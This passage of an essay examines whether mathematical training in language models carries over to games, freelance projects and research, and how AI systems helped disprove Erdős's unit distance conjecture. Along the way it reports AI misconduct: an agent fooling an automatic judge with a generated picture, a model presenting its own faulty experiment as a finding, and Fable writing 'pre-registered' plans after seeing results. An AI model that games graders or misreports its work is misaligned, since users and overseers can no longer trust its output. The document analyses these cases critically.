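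For the question of creative insight, it matters whether training gives a model new methods or makes it choose better among those it has. Cheng and colleagues favour the second explanation and offer a simple mathematical model of it, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Under their assumptions, reinforcement learning drops all strategies except those that were rewarded on the most relevant training problems, which stay in their original proportions to one another.

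Suppose that on a new question the untrained model would use algebra 20% of the time, search through cases 30% of the time and answer immediately 50% of the time. If the training problems rewarded algebra and searching equally, but not immediate answers, the trained model would use algebra 40% of the time and search 60% of the time. If only algebra works on the question, its chance of success doubles from 20% to 40%. If only an immediate answer works, its chance falls from 50% to zero. The first change would look like transfer and the second like forgetting, although the model has learned no new strategy in either case.

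Cheng and colleagues tested whether real models behave like this by collecting 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model, both before and after training. Another language model then sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster.

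Introductory programming textbooks teach binary search, and the original model had used it on other questions. Choosing it here was a better use of a known method, not a creative insight. Sixteen answers are also too few to show that the original model would never have used it on this question.

A related test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With one attempt, training raised the Qwen model's success rate on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33%. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 25. This could mean that training narrows what a model can do, or it could be luck, because the difference comes from two problems, one of which the original solved only three times and the other only once. On BoxNet, a puzzle the original almost always failed, training raised the share of problems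 solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

If training mostly changes which methods a model tries first, mathematics practice should help in subjects where the same methods work, such as step-by-step reasoning, and help much less with problems that need an approach mathematics never required.

### Models that learned nothing else

The previous section described a hypothetical contestant who had done nothing but olympiad problems since the age of four. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, trained language models in a way that comes close to this. Language models are normally pre-trained on trillions of words of general text before they are trained on problems. Hassid and colleagues skipped pre-training. They started with random parameters and trained models to imitate worked solutions from a collection of about 3.2 million mathematics questions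 and answers.

Their model with 7 billion parameters scored 43% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size and design that first had normal pre-training scored 67%. General pre-training therefore helps a good deal, but a model can reach a respectable score on a hard school mathematics contest without training on any other subject. The makers of the training collection had removed questions that closely resembled the test problems. The model without normal pre-training scored 0% on LiveCodeBench, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that a good AIME score by itself implies broad ability.

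Even the models with full pre-training showed almost no transfer between mathematics and programming. After training on mathematics they scored at most 0.4% on programming, and after training on programming they scored at most 0.1% on mathematics. These figures probably exaggerate the failure. Before this training, the largest model solved 56.5% of the problems on a standard mathematics test when the marking was lenient about where the answer appeared, but only 13.6% under strict marking. Training on programming probably made the model so used to one form of answer that it no longer produced the other, rather than erasing nearly all of its mathematical knowledge.

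Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that they trained models only by imitation and on only one subject at a time. Their results are consistent with the other evidence that imitation transfers badly, but do not show what effect reinforcement learning would have had.

### What code adds to mathematics

Many developers believe that pre-training on code makes a model better at reasoning in general, and some earlier experiments supported this. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by training models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens of text, with and without code. When they left the code out, they used more of everything else to keep the total the same.

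The models trained on code scored 14% lower on mathematics on average than those trained without it. Their scores were 47% lower on OlympiadBench and 23% lower on MATH, but hardly differed on simple school arithmetic. The models without code were trained on more mathematics in its place, so the result mainly shows that code is less useful for learning mathematics than the same amount of the other material, not that code harms mathematical ability.

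Zhao and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work to different definitions of code. They removed only standalone programs and kept pages that mix code with explanations, such as a worked finance problem with a short calculation. Earlier researchers had often put both in the same category. If Zhao and colleagues are right, those researchers credited programs with teaching models to reason when the explanations and visible steps had done so.

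Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics text with examples with clearly structured steps, without increasing the total, raised average mathematics scores by 18%. Scores on the hardest tests improved most, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. Scores on simple school problems fell by 2–6%, perhaps because those are easier to solve without an elaborate procedure.

Including mathematics in the training data had mixed effects on programming. Models trained with mathematics scored 37% higher than those trained without it on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 11% higher on LiveCodeBench, but 17% lower on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about what a given piece of code does. These results suggest that mathematics and programming share only some skills. Contest programming often depends on a mathematical idea, so it makes sense that mathematics helped most there.

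### Tuning for one coding benchmark

Transfer can fail even between more closely related tasks. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the most popular version of SWE-bench, come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) used Django's code to create three new kinds of task: writing a function from its description, finishing a half-written function, and repairing a broken one.

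They then tested seven models that other groups had trained specifically to do well on SWE-bench. Training had raised the SWE-bench score of one of them, Skywork-SWE, from 7% to 38%. It was better than its starting model at writing functions (69% against 64%) but worse at finishing them (58% against 60%) and at repairing them (42% against 47%). Across the seven models and four tests (these three and LiveCodeBench), 18 of the 28 scores fell and ten rose.

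Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, because each model had only one attempt at each task. Some of the larger falls happened because a model no longer followed the required format. The test was also slightly unfair, since the models had practised exploring a project with tools over many steps and now had to answer at once. Still, if a fivefold improvement on SWE-bench reflected better programming in general, we would expect at least some clear gains on the same project's code.

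DeepSWE-Preview, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, was the only model to improve on most of the tests (three of the four), though only one gain was larger than a point. This result fits the pattern in the mathematics experiments, but one model with a different starting point isn't enough to confirm it.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks come from public projects, where the programmers' fixes are also public. In 2024 OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that this version was increasingly contaminated, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

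The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or faulty. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct fixes. For example, a test might require a detail that the bug report never mentioned.

These percentages imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. A perfect programmer who failed only those tasks would score about 84%, three points above the record. A model that remembered the official fix could pass even the faulty tests, so near the top of the scale, a higher score might reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

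Removing leaked questions solves only part of the problem. Hassid and colleagues point out that developers now often respond to a hard new benchmark by collecting or generating many similar problems to train on.

Contamination also makes the transfer experiments harder to interpret. If a model's mathematics score rises partly because it has seen the problems, its scores elsewhere will seem to lag, and researchers may conclude that its new ability failed to transfer when the model had gained less ability than they assumed.

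### Small models and frontier systems

The biggest limitation of all these experiments is that the models are small. Most of the comparisons use models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the frontier systems that prove open conjectures. Even the best of the trained copies scored well below 70% on AIME 2024, a contest that became easy for leading models long ago. The companies that build frontier systems publish few such comparisons, and outsiders can't easily run them at that scale.

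Some evidence suggests that larger models generalize better from this training. In Huan and colleagues' audit, the small model S1.1-7B got worse at both other reasoning tasks and non-reasoning tasks, with indices of −25% and −166%. The larger S1.1-32B improved on other reasoning, with an index of 13%, and lost less on non-reasoning tasks, at −37%. The larger of two OpenThinker2 models also lost less on non-reasoning tasks, but its index on other reasoning was lower than the smaller model's, at 16% against 25%.

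Frontier developers train their models on many subjects together, partly to prevent narrow training from weakening other abilities. Training on mathematics is therefore unlikely to make a frontier model worse at writing emails, for example. But mixed training also makes it harder to tell which part of the training produced an ability.

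## Results on unfamiliar games and paid work

Outsiders can't easily repeat the training experiments on frontier models, but they can test these models on work very unlike mathematics problems. A good mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, and its author knows what a right answer looks like. Much other work lacks one or both of these features. The task may be unlike anything the worker has seen, or the client may have explained only part of what they want.

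### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests what a model does when nobody explains the task. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it consists of 135 hand-designed games. The player gets a screen and a few numbered actions, but no rules or stated aim. In one game, the player controls a container and has to reproduce a target pattern by combining two actions, one that turns the container and another that dips it in paint.

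People manage these games fairly easily. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They got through roughly nine games in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A model's score depends on both whether it finishes and how many actions it needs, so a program that blindly tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, because the number of actions measures how much experience the player needed.

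Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that ordinary people learn in about ten minutes. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In June, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics. A model could therefore be good at advanced mathematics and still do very poorly at unfamiliar games.

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records for the causes of failure. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 identified what both actions did within six moves, but never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it. The models also repeatedly mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on tests that only made sense in Breakout. In a third game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory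 of what clicking did, and did not recover on the second level, which required the real rule.

A test with only one level would have counted that last failure as a success, so benchmarks in general may record similar failures as successes. The confusion with Tetris also fits the training experiments, in which models mostly chose among methods they already had, a good strategy only when one of those methods applies.

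### From 0.43% to 99.9%

The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* then rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6 Astra also missed only one problem in Tier 4, so by then the same system led in both mathematics and unfamiliar games.

Astra got its near-perfect score in a harness suited to OpenAI's models. In the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, its best score was 62.7%. The main difference is how much the model retains between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the one suited to OpenAI's models also keeps its hidden reasoning and condenses long games so that the record still fits in the model's context.

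Memory affected Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", while in the standard harness it needed the maximum setting to reach 62.7%. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and using that harness also lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memory between moves, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

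At its maximum setting in the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games. It now reports that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra succeeded partly by turning the games into something like algebra. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for objects, rules and plans. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two mechanisms in order. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added combat rules, then a model of the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

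This is good evidence for the proxy view. In games that came without instructions, Astra described the situation in symbols, worked out the consequences and checked them, as mathematicians and programmers do. But this doesn't prove that mathematical training produced the skill. If OpenAI also trained Astra on many similar games, these were less unfamiliar than they looked.

The ARC Prize Foundation calls the result a step change but doesn't call Astra an AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are narrow. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. Real projects are more complicated and often have no definite end. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, but a computer can still check the result, as in mathematics.

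### Good at puzzles, lost in games

The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, has no instructions either. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver sees all the evidence at once, which is an important difference from ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to act to get any.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
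|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |

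Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, are about two points apart on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 70 points apart on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 did better than Sonnet on the puzzles and far worse on the games. Differences in harness may explain some of this, but a high score on ARC-AGI-2 didn't guarantee even a moderate score on ARC-AGI-3.

High mathematics scores didn't reliably predict success at the games either. Opus 5 wrote perfect proofs for all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad but scored only 30% on the games. The top models now do well on both the games and the puzzles. Every model in the table that scored more than 95% on the games also scored above 90% on the puzzles, but in July a model could score above 90% on the puzzles without exceeding 95% on the games. Skill at static problems may therefore be necessary for success at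 the games, but it wasn't sufficient.

### Freelance projects

Paid work differs from both games and mathematics because a person has to judge the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index to find out how far progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning carries over to economically valuable work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

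One client asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, plus realistic pictures of the new design in rose and yellow gold. For each project, three reviewers compare an AI agent's version with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The AI's automation rate is the share of projects it passes.

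The best agent at the launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Reviewers found that 45.6% of the failed projects were poor quality, often amateurish or childlike, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that stopped early. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

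Better test conditions probably account for part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July the standard budget was $50 ($150 for Fable 5). Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts.

Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 in mathematics, by 88% to about 75% on Tier 4. The two models ranked in the same order on paid work, but their scores were far lower. Anyone who took the 88% as a measure of general professional ability would have greatly overestimated what Fable 5 could deliver to a client. Even its ring, which was much better than earlier attempts, had crudely made prongs that no jeweller would accept.

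The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time for a project increased, whereas in programming, longer projects are harder for AI. Agents couldn't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours. People's sense of which jobs are hard is therefore a poor guide to what models find hard, as is their sense of which mathematics problems need ingenuity.

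### A judge that a picture can fool

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent that opened both versions of a project and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted this automatic judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human reviewers' rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

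In one example, a client wanted a realistic picture of a new bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge can only discover this by opening the 3D model in the right software and looking around it, which current agents do poorly.

This limits Yudkowsky's claim about training AI on anything that people can test. If a developer rewarded an agent whenever this judge approved its work, the agent might learn to fake pictures instead of designing bathrooms. Lean can't be fooled this way about whether a proof follows from its assumptions. But the judge ranked the models almost correctly, so a developer could still use it to tell which of two versions is better, and future judges may be more reliable.

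### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming allows a closer comparison because it has both tidy and untidy tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainer would merge the AI's change. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading covers whether the code works, whether its tests are good, whether it keeps to the project's style and whether it changes anything it shouldn't.

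In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison. AI had solved every problem in a leading programming contest more than a year earlier, but a contest score doesn't measure whether other people could work with the code.

The number warrants some caution because Cognition sells an AI programmer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates an earlier version of the benchmark "Not enough info". The benchmark is also demanding, and no human score is available to show how often a competent outside programmer would satisfy the same maintainers.

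### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by testing models on its own work, whose standards it knew well. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% on a task means that Epoch AI could hand that task over to the model.

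In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each. They warn that this doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. Epoch AI would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Mathematics problems seldom test for this kind of mistake, because the solver doesn't have to check whether a faulty setup produced the equation.

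A month later Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

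The 17-point gap is evidence against using a leaderboard to judge practical ability. If two models have the same benchmark index and one is much better at a real job, the index does not measure something the job requires. However, the sample is small, and all the tasks come from a single research organisation. On another test with a different set of jobs, the same two models rank in the opposite order.

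That test is GDPx, which contains 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2, but find Astra bad at software engineering. Safety filters lower both scores by stopping the models from attempting some biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable on Agents' Last Exam, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), though Astra was scored on all 122 tasks and Fable on only 113. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the business tasks of AutomationBench with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4%, with the older GPT-6 Astra well behind, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

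Frontier models as a group score far higher than weaker ones on nearly all of these tests, so a mathematics score helps to separate strong models from weak ones. It is much less useful for choosing among the strongest. One would expect this pattern if models share a large general component and also differ in more specific skills that matter at work.

### Working out what people want

Ordinary errands are easier than chip design but less well specified. ShellBench asks agents to carry out personal tasks using emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one scenario, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they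 recommended paying a bill twice or paying the wrong amount in 40.3% of attempts.

*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom. According to the post, Astra can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted, and it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user asked for. These are one writer's impressions, but they fit Epoch AI's results and suggest a cause. Heavy training against automatic graders would make a model better at satisfying graders, but not necessarily better at satisfying users.

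### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several open-ended projects and described them in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He judges Fable to be almost there and calls this "Jagged AGI". His examples have no scoring rule or comparison group, but they show in more detail than a percentage score would where a very capable model goes wrong.

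In one impressive result, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. This shows practical problem-solving with an unfamiliar device, but the task was still programming, so it is weak evidence of skills less related to programming.

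A business plan was a better test of breadth. Mollick wanted a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about local governments' planned parks and water projects before the official call for bids. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students. He didn't launch the business, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run it.

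The humanities project showed the weakness most clearly. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a famously hard literature course with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to create a fun, engaging version of it. Fable first built a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself.

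Something similar happened when Fable wrote a research paper on a question it chose itself, about what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It found that a cut from $50 to $1 in Colorado raised registrations by about 17%. Later records showed no comparable rise in business activity, which suggests that many of the new companies did little. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods in advance, but it never filed the plans outside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. One anecdote can't establish how good models are at research, but the paper's growth is what one would expect from a system that has learned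 to satisfy reviewers one objection at a time.

### Missing context or missing judgement

Supporters of the proxy view can reply that these gaps are closing too fast to matter. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to saturation within months. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 scored 26% in July, and by November the best model scored 53.9%. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. According to Hindustan Times, Fable got better at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and it beat most systems built for that purpose.

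The robot result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only get better at what they practise. Anyone who had predicted that a particular game or office task would always be beyond them would probably have been proved wrong within the year. But rapid progress alone doesn't show that mathematical ability carries over to other tasks. Between October and November, the Claude models' score on Epoch AI's tasks rose from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, although OpenAI's models were already close to perfect on the hardest mathematics benchmark. Anthropic seems to have improved something other than mathematical skill, because if these tasks depended mainly on mathematics, OpenAI's models should have led on them too.

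Another reply is that the models lack context, not judgement. An employee has spent months learning what colleagues like, while a model gets a prompt and some files. Mollick wasn't sure whether the Auden website was dull because the model had poor taste or because he hadn't explained what he wanted. The software around a model can also affect its results greatly. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, and Astra's memory raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

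But missing context can't explain all of the failures. The agents on the Remote Labor Index had the client's brief and files, and the index excluded projects that required talking to the client. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style before asking for a graphic, and still got a chart cluttered with too much information. A model didn't need to know Epoch AI's customs to see that an experiment with a faulty setting hadn't discovered anything. And when a model prefers its own draft to a better one by a person, it has both drafts to compare.

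Models can find some of these faults when told to look for them. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were usually too optimistic about their own work, and the results improved when another agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. This suggests that better software could partly fix poor self-criticism. But Mollick's Fable also had critics for both the Auden course and the research paper. They caught factual errors but did not object that the course was dull or that nobody would want to read 182 pages.

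## Open mathematical problems solved with AI

A famous open problem, unlike the Auden course that Mollick asked Fable to design, has an exact statement, and everyone would welcome a proof. Solving an open problem is also better evidence of creativity than solving a contest problem. Somebody has to solve a contest problem before setting it, whereas generations of mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, so the methods experts try first had presumably failed too. A solution can still come from routine work on a huge scale, so it is important to know how the proof works, who supplied which part and how new its main idea is.

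### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Rescaling the grid gives more unit distances. In a grid of n points with whole-number coordinates, a point can have twelve others at distance 5. Four lie along an axis, and eight lie 3 units away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances, giving about 6n pairs. Using a distance of √325 instead gives about 12n pairs, because 325 equals 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15², so a point can have 24 others at that distance. By choosing the distance carefully as the grid grows, Erdős reached n^(1 +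 C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, however small.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. For arbitrarily large n, it constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). The company had given a general-purpose reasoning model a collection of Erdős's problems, with no special software to guide the search for proofs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's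 coding agent.

The decisive idea comes from algebraic number theory. If we write the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then (3 + 4i)/5 lies at distance 1 from zero, so adding it to a point moves that point by one unit. The aim is to find a set of numbers with many pairs exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians can build many larger number systems by including further roots such as √5 or √13, and any of these could replace Erdős's grid.

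The model kept the allowed size of the numbers fixed and used larger and larger number systems. The more natural approach is to pick one larger system and take more and more of its numbers. Sawin explains that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, whichever system one picks, so trying it would not suggest that changing the system helps.

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose each enlargement of the system multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit steps from each point by 2. After f enlargements there are n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f unit steps. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 steps, which gives roughly n^1.1 pairs. The real factors are far less favourable, and one simple version of the proof gives an exponent of 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 is enough to refute the conjecture. The proof requires a system whose numbers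 do not become too thinly spread as it grows, and number theorists had known since the 1960s that such systems exist.

### Judgements of the unit distance proof

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it. For example, the model's proof controlled many prime numbers at once, but Sawin noticed that controlling one was enough. The mathematicians also wrote the companion paper and found closely related work that the model's paper did not cite.

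Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and felt relieved the next morning when he learned it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals, without hesitation.

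Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number systems of growing size. A hint that settles k yes-or-no choices can save up to 2^k attempts, or about a thousand when k is ten. A model that can make a thousand attempts for each one a human makes can therefore do without a fair amount of insight. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof are fairly short, and that those for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem would be much longer, because that proof used several surprising ideas.

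Other mathematicians in the group were more impressed by the idea itself. Daniel Litt called the result the first produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself. He compared it to a few famous problems that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and suggested people may have missed this one because they believed Erdős or didn't know the relevant number theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, though nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without that proof.

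The best evidence that the idea wasn't routine is that Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using only number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but didn't pursue it, because such constructions are hard to think through and often fail. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, reports that it went through a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the right one.

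This result seems to me to meet a reasonable standard of creative insight.

The idea was new to the problem, it settled a question that had been open for 80 years, and an expert who had considered it had not pursued it. The result is weaker evidence that models can match the deepest human ideas, because much of the success came from patience and a willingness to doubt Erdős.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

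The nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in a vertical strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that they all lie on the line down the middle of this strip, where the real part is 1/2. Zeros far from that line would make the prime numbers less evenly spread. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region narrows higher up.

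An OpenAI model then proved that there are no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, the error is at most about 10⁷⁰, which is tiny compared with the roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes in that range. If the full Riemann hypothesis is true, the error is at most about 10⁴⁰.

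Less is public about how the model found this proof. OpenAI produced most of its October results with one fixed procedure, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the zeta result as an exception and notes that people edited the write-up for readability. Leech and colleagues infer that the proof took far more computing than the average result. It has a complete Lean version, and the formal statement is nine lines long, which leaves little room for error in translating the theorem into Lean.

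The 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a method of counting primes by removing the multiples of smaller numbers and tracking the error. It describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. But the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), thought a human author would have earned an instant Fields Medal.

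These judgements are compatible because one concerns the methods used and the other the result. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that didn't also prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Experts had evidently overestimated how much new theory the problem needed. The case is strong evidence that models can find valuable combinations of known methods that specialists have missed, but weak evidence that they can create new concepts.

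### The Riemann hypothesis

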